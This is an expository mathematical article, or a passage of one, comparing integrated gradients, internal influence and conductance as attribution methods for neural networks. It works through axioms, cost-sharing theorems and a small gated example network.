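# How integrated gradients, conductance and internal influence are related

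## What it means to score an input or an internal unit

A neural network computes one list of numbers from another. Attribution methods explain a particular output by scoring each thing that went into it. Some score the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Others score internal units, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

Three of these methods have similar formulas, all of which average derivatives of the same output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which divides a change in the output among the inputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced internal influence, the average sensitivity of the output to an internal unit. A few months later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan published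 conductance, the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that passes through a given unit. Do the three methods' scores agree, and when can one be calculated from another?

### The network as a function

Most networks produce many numbers. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gives a score to each of 1,000 categories. An attribution explains a single number, so the user has to pick one, which Leino and colleagues call the quantity of interest. The user can pick the score for "cat" to ask why the network classifies a picture as a cat, or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" to ask how it tells cats from dogs. When Leino and colleagues subtracted the "convertible" score from the "sports car" score for a picture of a sports car, the most influential unit in the layer they examined corresponded to the region around the car's hard top.

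Explaining a language model requires the same choice. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) examines, among other things, why a model that fills in blanks would choose "is" rather than "are". From here on, f(x) is the quantity of interest, always a single number, at the input x = (x1, …, xn).

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast f changes as x_i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient, which is why explanation methods so often use it.

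To score internal units, one cuts the network at a layer. Let h(x) be the activations of that layer, meaning the values its units take, and let g compute the output from them. Then

f(x) = g(h(x)).

This is the layer split; Leino and colleagues call it a slice. The chain rule of school calculus connects its two halves:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i).

The first factor is the response of the output to unit j, and the second is the response of unit j to input i. Their product is the effect of input i on the output through unit j, and the sum adds these effects over every unit in the layer. The total on the left is the same for any choice of layer, but the individual terms on the right depend on that choice because each layer has different units.

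The factor ∂g/∂h_j measures how g changes when unit j's activation changes and the other units in the layer stay fixed. If the layer has more units than the network has inputs, there may be no way to change the input so that only unit j changes. The derivative is still well defined, because g accepts any activations, including combinations that h never produces.

### Sensitivity and contribution

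In a simple network that computes f = 3x, raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03 whether x starts at 2 or 2,000, so the sensitivity of f to x is 3 everywhere.

The contribution of x is how much of the output is due to x, measured relative to a baseline value. It depends on how far x has moved from that baseline. With a baseline of x = 0, an input of 2 contributes 6 and an input of 10 contributes 30. An input of 0 contributes nothing, although the output is just as sensitive to x there.

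The input x is compared with a baseline, x′. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened without it. A contribution method therefore divides up the difference f(x) − f(x′). For an internal unit, the corresponding difference is the change in its activation, Δh_j = h_j(x) − h_j(x′).

The mathematics does not determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and an embedding of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also gives the average input, a random sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as options. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, add padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text for language models.

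A plain derivative needs no baseline, but scores that use one depend on which baseline is chosen. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Mamalakis and colleagues trained to compute the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. Against a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they fall broadly on the tropics and subtropics. Against the average of 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they fall on land and the midlatitude oceans. Both sets of scores are right, but they answer different questions.

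Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model of somebody's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. An investor with a spare dollar wants the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, and should put the dollar into the second investment. Suppose instead that the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the resulting $115,000 came from. The first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, evidently a slip, since the two must add up to the total.)

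In a linear model, multiplying each sensitivity by how far its input has moved from the baseline gives that input's contribution. Ancona and colleagues write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear, but this can't mean that the rankings always match, because the two rankings disagree in their own linear investment model.

When the function is nonlinear, that conversion can fail badly. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* gives the example min(x, 5), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 8. The output rises by 5, all of it due to x, the only input. But the function is flat at 8, so the sensitivity there is 0, and multiplying it by the input gives x an attribution of 0. The same post reports this happening in Inception, an image classifier, with a photograph of a fireboat. The network's score for "fireboat"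 was 0.999961, but multiplying each pixel by its derivative and adding the results gave 0.000046. The score had flattened out by about a fifth of the picture's full brightness, so the derivatives at full brightness reflected almost none of the rise.

Higgs and colleagues compared plain derivatives with scores from methods that roughly weight the derivative by the input. They used a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. Across 500 points, the correlation lay between −0.08 and 0.02. It was this low partly because two of the three Lorenz variables are negative about as often as they are positive, so multiplying by them scrambles the signs. When the signs were ignored, the correlation rose to at most 0.35, still too weak to predict one set of scores reliably from the other.

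### Names for the two questions

The literature has no standard terms for this distinction. Leino and colleagues separate "influence", the sensitivity of the quantity of interest, from "attribution", the amount of it that one can credit to a neuron, and they suspect that each has its own uses. Others make much the same distinction but disagree on what "saliency" means. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about language processing, reserves the word for contribution, whereas Higgs and colleagues use it for the plain derivative. In *Attribution Methods*, the documentation of the explanation library TruLens, multiplying a gradient by the activation converts it from "influence space" to "attribution space". *Layer Attribution*, the documentation of the Captum library, describes a similar switch and uses the terms "local" and "global" from Ancona and colleagues.

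| Source | Term for sensitivity | Term for contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | influence | attribution |
| Ancona and colleagues | local attribution | global attribution |
| *The elephant in the interpretability room* | sensitivity | saliency |
| Higgs and colleagues | sensitivity, or saliency | attribution |
| TruLens | influence space | attribution space |

The terms "global" and "sensitivity" also have other meanings in the literature. Many authors, including Higgs and colleagues, call an explanation "global" when it describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, which is different from contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" for a requirement on contributions: if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain derivative, which is sensitivity in the ordinary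 sense, fails this requirement, as min(x, 5) shows.

Here, "influence" always means a unit's influence on the output of a trained network. The word has a second meaning in machine learning, where influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would differ if a training example had been missing from the training data or had counted for more. Captum has a method called InternalInfluence for units and a separate module, documented in its *Influential Examples*, for scoring training examples by their effect on test examples. Research on scoring training examples is active, and methods such as *LoRIF* (2026) try to make the estimates practical for large models. *STRIDE* is especially easy to mistake for a unit-scoring method because it works with a model's internal activations, but it scores training examples.

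### The example network

One small network serves as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

h2 = x1

The output is their product, f = h1·h2. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The function max(z, 0), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It has no derivative at z = 0, but a single missing point does not change an average taken along a line that crosses it.

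With both inputs rising together from the baseline, the network computes these values:

| x1 = x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So f rises from 0 to 1, and both activation changes, Δh1 and Δh2, equal 1. All of f's rise comes in the second half of the path, because h1 stays at 0 until the inputs add up to more than 1. The input x1 affects the output through both h1 and h2, while x2 affects it only through h1.

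The unit h1 works as a gate that opens late, and h2 is the value it lets through. This arrangement is ordinary in current networks. Language models mostly use the transformer architecture, which alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and the feed-forward layers used to apply a ReLU or something similar to each unit separately. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced that design. The most common version today, SwiGLU, computes

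(x·W_up ⊙ SiLU(x·W_gate))·W_down,

where the three W's are tables of learned weights, SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) counts Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models built this way. It also mentions a variant called ReGLU, whose gate is a ReLU. The example network is in effect a ReGLU with one gate and one value, plus the constant −1 that delays the opening.

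Dividing credit between a gate and a value is a practical problem in such models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the gate as setting how much passes and the value as setting what passes. In its experiments on small language models, freezing the value at an average level recovered two to eight times as much of the signal under study as freezing the gate the same way.

Attribution methods have had trouble with products before. Ancona and colleagues used ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), a function similar to the example, as a counterexample for DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT's scores are meant to add up to the change in output, but on that function they do not.

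For the example network, the chain rule gives ∂g/∂h1 = h2 and ∂g/∂h2 = h1, so the sensitivity of the output to each unit is the current value of the other. In f = 3x, the derivative is constant, and multiplying it by the change in x gives the contribution. In the example network, the derivative with respect to h1 rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. Multiplying the sensitivity by Δh1 is therefore meaningful only if we specify where the sensitivity was measured, or over which points it was averaged. The question is whether some choice of average makes the product equal to the unit's contribution, and what conditions on the network, or on the path from baseline to input, this requires.

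## Integrated gradients: dividing an output change among the inputs

The gradient at the input misses a contribution when the output has already levelled off, or saturated, as in the min(x, 5) example. The function f = min(2x, 1) also saturates. As x increases from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, f stops rising at x = 0.5.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. For min(2x, 1), the gradient is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is also 1, gives x a score of 1.

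### The formula

When there are several inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues move all of them together along the straight line from x′ to x. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average of the derivative along the line. In practice a computer averages the gradient over a number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300.

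Four evenly spaced points are enough for the example network. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t. Below t = 0.5, the gate h1 and both derivatives are 0. Above it, f = (x1 + x2 − 1)·x1, so ∂f/∂x1 = 3t − 1 and ∂f/∂x2 = t.

| t | ∂f/∂x1 | ∂f/∂x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 0.875 | 1.625 | 0.875 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Both inputs change by 1, so the scores equal these averages, 5/8 for x1 and 3/8 for x2. The exact integrals give the same numbers. The scores add up to 1, the change in the output. x1 has the higher score because it helps to open the gate and also supplies the value that passes through.

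The gradient at the input is (2, 1). Multiplying it by the changes in the inputs gives a total contribution of 3, but the output changed by only 1. A gradient taken at a single point can therefore overstate contributions as well as miss them.

Because of the factor x_i − x′_i, an input that equals its baseline always scores 0. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a blackbird with a black image as the baseline. The black pixels score 0, even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black image and a white one. The averaged scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines.

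### Other paths from baseline to input

The inputs could also travel from baseline to input by another route. Let γ(t) be the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives input i the score

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt,

where γ_i′(t) is the speed at which input i is moving. An input earns credit only while it moves, and the amount depends on how strongly the output responds to it at that moment. On the straight line the speed is always x_i − x′_i, which gives back the formula for integrated gradients.

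In the example network, suppose x1 moves from 0 to 1 first, while x2 stays at 0. The sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 1, so the output stays at 0 and x1 gets no credit. When x2 then moves from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and x2 gets all the credit. If x2 moves first, x1 gets all the credit instead.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5/8 | 3/8 |
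| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total is 1 every time, but its division between the inputs depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate this with the product x1·x2 in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The path is a curve between opposite corners of the unit square, the score of x1 is the area under the curve, and the score of x2 is the area above it. The two areas always make up the whole square, and the diagonal path divides it in half.

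The average over all orders is the Shapley value from game theory. With n inputs there are n! orders, far too many to try for a 100 by 100 pixel image, which has 10,000 inputs. One could sample a few orders at random, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that each one takes 10,000 runs of the network.

Leaving aside how much computation each takes, it isn't obvious whether integrated gradients or the Shapley value divides the output better. For min(x1, x2), x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives it the whole output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

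Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a more lopsided example, x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so x1 gets 100/101 of the output and x2 gets 1/101. The Shapley value again gives each input half, a split they consider naive.

### Why the scores add up

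Every path method has the property of completeness, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). To prove it, add the scores and move the sum inside the integral:

Σ_i A_i = ∫₀¹ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt.

By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is d/dt f(γ(t)), the rate at which f changes along the path. Integrating this rate gives the total change, f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The individual scores can still depend on the path, even though their total depends only on its endpoints.

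The textbook theorem requires a smooth function, and a network with ReLUs has kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of size zero. Lerma and Lucas object that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and has a derivative of 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its derivative gives 0, even though the function climbs from 0 to 1.

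Completeness can be proved under two stronger conditions. The function f must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The example network meets both conditions, since the straight line crosses its kink only once, at t = 0.5.

The function max(x1, x2) fails the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole line lies on the kink. Software will usually return scores anyway, by treating the ReLU's missing derivative at 0 as 0. The scores are then (0, 1) if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, but (1, 0) if it uses ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

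Scores can also be unstable close to a kink. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x1 − x2| with a baseline of (0, 0). The scores are −1 and 1.001 at the input (1, 1.001), but 1 and −0.999 at the nearby input (1, 0.999). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps cannot happen when the gradient changes at a limited rate, a condition that rules out kinks.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a principled reason to prefer one method, and they did not trust experiments to provide one. A common test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's output falls. But the output may fall only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. They instead listed properties that any good method should have, which they call axioms.

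| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). |
| Linearity | If f is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. |
| Dummy | An input that f does not depend on scores 0. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes f, and the two have the same value and the same baseline, they get the same score. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |

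Integrated gradients satisfies all five wherever the derivatives it needs exist. Linearity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. An input that f ignores has a derivative of 0 throughout, so it scores 0. Two interchangeable inputs with the same start and end values have equal values and equal derivatives all along the line, so they get equal scores. The scores depend on the function's derivatives, which are the same however the network computes the function. A later section discusses the dispute over whether a score should satisfy completeness.

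Sundararajan and colleagues reject DeepLIFT because it violates implementation invariance. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, which they argue do not obey the chain rule. The two sides of the formula they use to illustrate this are actually equal, because the middle terms cancel. The chain rule does fail for these ratios, but only when functions have several inputs.

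### Cost sharing

Economists had the formula for integrated gradients decades before there were deep networks to explain. They used it to divide the cost of a shared facility among its customers, where customer i demands an amount x_i and serving everyone costs C(x). Under the Aumann–Shapley method, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, customers pay, for each unit they demand, the average marginal cost of that demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero to x. This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan later developed the method into a pricing rule.

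Economists also studied which axioms lead to the Aumann–Shapley method. *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (1999) considers methods that are additive (the share of a combined cost is the sum of the shares) and satisfy the dummy axiom. Among these, only Aumann–Shapley both is independent of the units of measurement and charges everyone the average cost when the goods are interchangeable. *Cost sharing* extends the method to piecewise linear cost functions, which can have kinks, and proves that the extension is unique.

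Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) contains the theorem that mattered most for neural networks. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths, which they call an ensemble. A path from the baseline to the input is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction along it. The Shapley value is the ensemble that gives equal weight to every order of changing the inputs one at a time.

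The theorem is easiest to picture when demands are whole numbers, the case that *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) analyses. A path adds one unit of demand at a time and charges each increase in cost to the customer whose demand has just grown. An average of paths can be pictured as a flow across a grid from zero demand to full demand, splitting and merging at the junctions. Each customer pays the cost increases along the edges where their demand grows, weighted by the flow through each edge. Without Dummy, a method could charge an increase to a customer whose demand had not grown, or divide every bill in fixed proportions.

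Moulin and Vohra explicitly assume that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Friedman's theorem relies on the same assumptions. Both are natural when people split a bill, but neither is reasonable for a neural network.

### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients in two steps. Citing Friedman, they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that methods that average over paths, such as the Shapley value, satisfy the axioms too. Later authors found gaps in both steps.

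Lundstrom and colleagues found the gap in the use of Friedman's theorem. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Paths that double back then also satisfy the axioms, but the theorem does not cover them.

The counterexample uses f = x1·x2 with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the way up, the output stays at 0 because x1 is 0. On the way across, the output rises from 0 to 1, so x1 gets a score of 1. On the way down, it falls back to 0, so x2 gets a score of −1. The scores (1, −1) add up to 0, which is the total change in output. But the only monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is the straight line between them, where the output is always 0 and both scores are 0, so no average of monotone paths can produce (1, −1).

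The same trick gives absurd scores in the example network. Suppose the path first goes clockwise around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). The loop adds 1 to the score of x1 and subtracts 1 from the score of x2, giving (13/8, −5/8). A second loop gives (21/8, −13/8). The scores still sum to 1 and the four axioms still hold, but x2 has a negative score even though raising x2 never lowers the output in the square.

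To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may have a negative score if f never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the ensembles of monotone path methods.

The proof adds a linear function to the network, steep enough that the sum never decreases as any input increases, so that Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. The axioms fix each input's score for the linear function as its coefficient times the change in the input. Subtracting these scores gives the result for the original network. This proof works for smooth functions, and a further theorem extends the result to networks with ReLUs, as long as almost all the paths in the average spend no time at points where the network is not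 differentiable.

Papers by Xu and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi had also drawn on the cost-sharing literature. Lundstrom and colleagues give counterexamples to claims in both papers and repair the claims with the same axiom. The axiom is a real restriction, though. The activations of a network's hidden units can reverse direction even while its inputs move in a straight line, which matters for conductance.

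### Singling out the straight line

The symmetry step fails for a different reason, which Lerma and Lucas identified. Symmetry constrains a path only when two inputs have the same baseline and the same value. Otherwise, the path doesn't have to be straight.

Suppose that, as t goes from 0 to 1, each input has covered a fraction t^(1+d) of its distance d from the baseline, so that inputs with further to go start more slowly. Two inputs with the same baseline and value still move together, which is all that symmetry requires. For f = x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 2), the straight line gives each input a score of 1. The curved path, x1 = t² and x2 = 2t³, gives scores of 4/5 and 6/5. Lerma and Lucas present their own counterexample as artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification.

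Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, the requirement that scores not depend on units. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, should not change its score. The bent path violates this requirement. If we measure x2 in units twice as large, its value becomes 1, the two inputs change at the same rate, and the scores become 1 and 1.

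A monotone path must be straight if it satisfies scale invariance and symmetry. By scale invariance, we can rescale the inputs so that every one that changes runs from 0 to 1. These inputs then have the same baseline and value, so by symmetry they must stay equal along the path, which makes the path the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other results do not assume a path method. One replaces the symmetry and dummy axioms with proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when f depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 2), the output is 27 and the scores must be 9 and 18. Integrated gradients gives these scores, while the Shapley value gives 10 and 17. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more sensible for investors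 sharing a return than for the inputs of a network.

Another result uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if f responds at least as strongly to one input as to another at every point, the first input's score per unit of change be at least as high as the second's. The same must hold when the inputs belong to two different functions. A further result, for smooth functions only, starts from the rule that credit for a product of powers is divided among the inputs in proportion to their exponents.

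These theorems show what one must accept to arrive at integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey object that each characterization fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. That objection is too strong for the proportionality result, which starts with every method that uses a baseline and derives the straight-line path. But someone who finds proportionality unconvincing has no reason to accept the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists, because no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

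Researchers still propose other paths. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that for any chosen path, the paper's axioms allow only one way of scoring along it, the path integral above, and concludes that the remaining question is which path to use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses paths that follow causal dependencies among the inputs. The method keeps completeness and symmetry under some conditions on those dependencies, but gives up another standard axiom.

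### The open conjecture

Without non-decreasing positivity, paths that double back satisfy the other axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that averages of paths, monotone or not, are the only methods that satisfy them, provided there is a limit on the length of the paths. Without a limit, one could average over paths with more and more laps of the square, and the scores could grow to plus and minus infinity.

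The later papers do not settle the conjecture. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (journal version, May 2025) assume further axioms in each of their theorems, and the conjecture is about what happens without them. *GRALIS* (2026) covers paths that double back, but it starts from different axioms.

The conjecture is false, however, for networks built only from smooth functions. A counterexample uses a function f of two inputs with a baseline of (0, 0). If m is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 at the baseline, a new method can add m to the integrated gradient of x1 and subtract m from that of x2. The total is unchanged, so completeness holds. The new scores are linear in f and depend only on the function. If f ignores either input, then m = 0, so dummy holds too.

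We now apply this method to f = sin(k·x1)·sin(k·x2)/k. The first derivatives of f never exceed 1 in size, so a path of length L, or any average of such paths, can give x1 a score of at most L. But m equals k, which can be arbitrarily large, so no average of paths with limited length can match these scores for every k. The calculation does not carry over directly to networks with ReLUs, because their second derivatives do not exist at the kinks.

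## Internal influence: the average sensitivity of the output to a unit

Integrated gradients averages a derivative and then multiplies the average by the change in the input, in order to divide the change in the output among the input features. Leino and colleagues' internal influence omits the multiplication and scores a unit by how strongly the output responds to it, averaged over inputs that the user chooses.

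With the layer split f(x) = g(h(x)), the internal influence of unit j is

I_j = ∫ ∂g/∂h_j (h(x)) · P(x) dx,

where P is a probability distribution over inputs, the distribution of interest. To estimate the integral, one draws inputs from P, runs the network on each, calculates the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation, and averages the results. An influence of 2 means that a small increase in the activation raises the output by about twice as much, on average, if the other units in the layer stay fixed.

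### Choosing the layer, the quantity and the distribution

The choice of layer determines which units get scores. Leino and colleagues favour layers deep inside the network for explanations that should hold for many inputs. A unit that responds to wheels can matter in many pictures of cars, even if the wheels occupy different pixels in each one.

The quantity of interest determines what the scores explain. When Leino and colleagues compared "sports car" with "convertible", the hard top stood out. When they used the "sports car" score alone, the two most influential units in the same layer corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car, both of which a convertible also has.

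The distribution of interest, P, determines which inputs the explanation is about. If P always produces the same input, the average is the derivative at that input, and the score explains a single prediction. If P covers pictures of cats, the score shows which units matter to the "cat" output across those pictures. If P covers the whole dataset, the score shows which units matter across all kinds of pictures.

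P can also include artificial inputs. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, which applies the same kind of average to a network's inputs, points out that a Gaussian distribution around one input gives SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. A uniform distribution along the line from baseline to input gives the average used in integrated gradients. Captum's InternalInfluence method offers only the uniform distribution, by default with a baseline of zero and 50 points. A Captum user who wants the influence over all pictures of cats has to average the gradients separately.

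### Influence in the example network

In the example network, suppose the inputs are uniform on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with both equal to t. The derivative with respect to h1 is h2 = t, and its average is 1/2. The derivative with respect to h2 is h1, which is 0 up to t = 0.5 and 2t − 1 after that. Its average is

∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 1/4.

The scores add up to 3/4, although the output changes by 1. They are average slopes, which need not add up to the change in output.

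Part of h1's score comes from the lower half of the line, where h1 is 0. The output would still change there if h1 alone increased, so this half contributes 1/8 to the total score of 1/2.

Other distributions give other scores:

| Distribution of interest | Influence of h1 | Influence of h2 |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline (0, 0) alone | 0 | 0 |
| The input (1, 1) alone | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform on the line between them | 1/2 | 1/4 |
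| Uniform on the unit square | 1/2 | 1/6 |

### Averaging over activations

The derivative in the formula depends on an input only through the activations that the input produces. Leino and colleagues prove, as their Lemma 1, that one can therefore average over activations directly. If P_h is the distribution of h(x) when x comes from P, then

I_j = ∫ ∂g/∂h_j (z) · P_h(z) dz.

This holds because all inputs that produce the same activations z have the same derivative, so together they contribute that derivative times their total probability, P_h(z). For a finite set of images, grouping the inputs this way only rearranges the terms of a sum. One could therefore record a layer's activations once and then work with g alone.

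The average must be taken over the activations that the inputs produce, weighted by how often they occur. In the example, as the inputs move along their straight line, the activations (h1, h2) go from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2) and then to (1, 1), with half of the inputs on each segment. Averaging over this path again gives 1/2 for h1 and 1/4 for h2. Averaging over the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in activation space would give h2 a score of 1/2, which is wrong for these inputs.

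### Three axioms for inputs

Leino and colleagues also justify their measure with axioms, but these differ from the axioms behind integrated gradients. They start with the influence of a network's inputs, written I_i(f, P).

Linear agreement requires that if f = α1·x1 + … + αn·xn, then the influence of x_i is its coefficient α_i, whatever the distribution.

Distributional marginality requires x_i to have the same influence on two functions if their derivatives with respect to x_i are equal with probability 1 under P. The axiom adapts a principle from game theory, under which a player's importance depends only on what that player adds. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a related principle that contribution methods can follow, called strong monotonicity. If one function's derivative with respect to an input is never negative, and a second function's is at least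 as large everywhere, the input's attribution must be at least as large in magnitude for the second function. This condition compares the functions over their whole domain, while Leino and colleagues compare them only at points that P produces, because a deep network behaves unpredictably away from its data.

Distribution linearity requires the influence over a mixture of distributions to be the weighted average of the influences over each one. If 30% of the pictures are of cats and 70% are of dogs, the influence over all the pictures is 0.3 times the influence over the cat pictures plus 0.7 times the influence over the dog pictures.

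Theorem 1 states that the average derivative is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms. The proof starts with a distribution P_a that always produces the same point a. Let c be the value of ∂f/∂x_i at a. The linear function c·x_i has derivative c everywhere, so at a it has the same derivative as f. No other point matters under P_a, so by distributional marginality x_i has the same influence on f as on c·x_i. By linear agreement, that influence is c. Therefore

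I_i(f, P_a) = ∂f/∂x_i (a).

Any distribution P is a mixture of such single points, in which a has weight P(a). By distribution linearity, the influence over P is the corresponding mixture of influences:

I_i(f, P) = ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (a) · P(a) da.

The average derivative satisfies the axioms because the derivative of a linear function is its coefficient everywhere, functions with equal derivatives have equal average derivatives, and the average over a mixture of distributions is the weighted sum of the averages over each distribution, with the same weights as the mixture.

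All three axioms are necessary, because for any two of them, another measure satisfies both. Without distributional marginality, the average effect of raising x_i by a full unit would also qualify. Without distribution linearity, the median derivative would also qualify. On the line in the example network, the median derivative with respect to h2 is 0, because the gate is shut for half of the inputs. Without linear agreement, twice the average derivative would also qualify.

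The proof relies mostly on distributional marginality, the assumption that only the derivative at P's points can affect the score. This assumption lets the proof replace a complicated function with a linear one, but it already contains most of the conclusion.

### What a critic could refuse

Linear agreement is unsuitable for measuring contributions. When x goes from 0 to 2 in f = 3x, it contributes 6, but linear agreement requires a score of 3. If the axiom instead required the coefficient times the change in the input, the same proof would give the average derivative times that change. For internal units, the corresponding product is scaled influence. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), some recent methods still score units by multiplying an average gradient by the total change in activation.

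Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object to the sign of the score. If a unit computes h = −x and the output equals h, the unit's influence is +1, even though the output falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from 0 to 1. The score is correct as a sensitivity, since raising h would raise the output, but it would have the wrong sign as a contribution.

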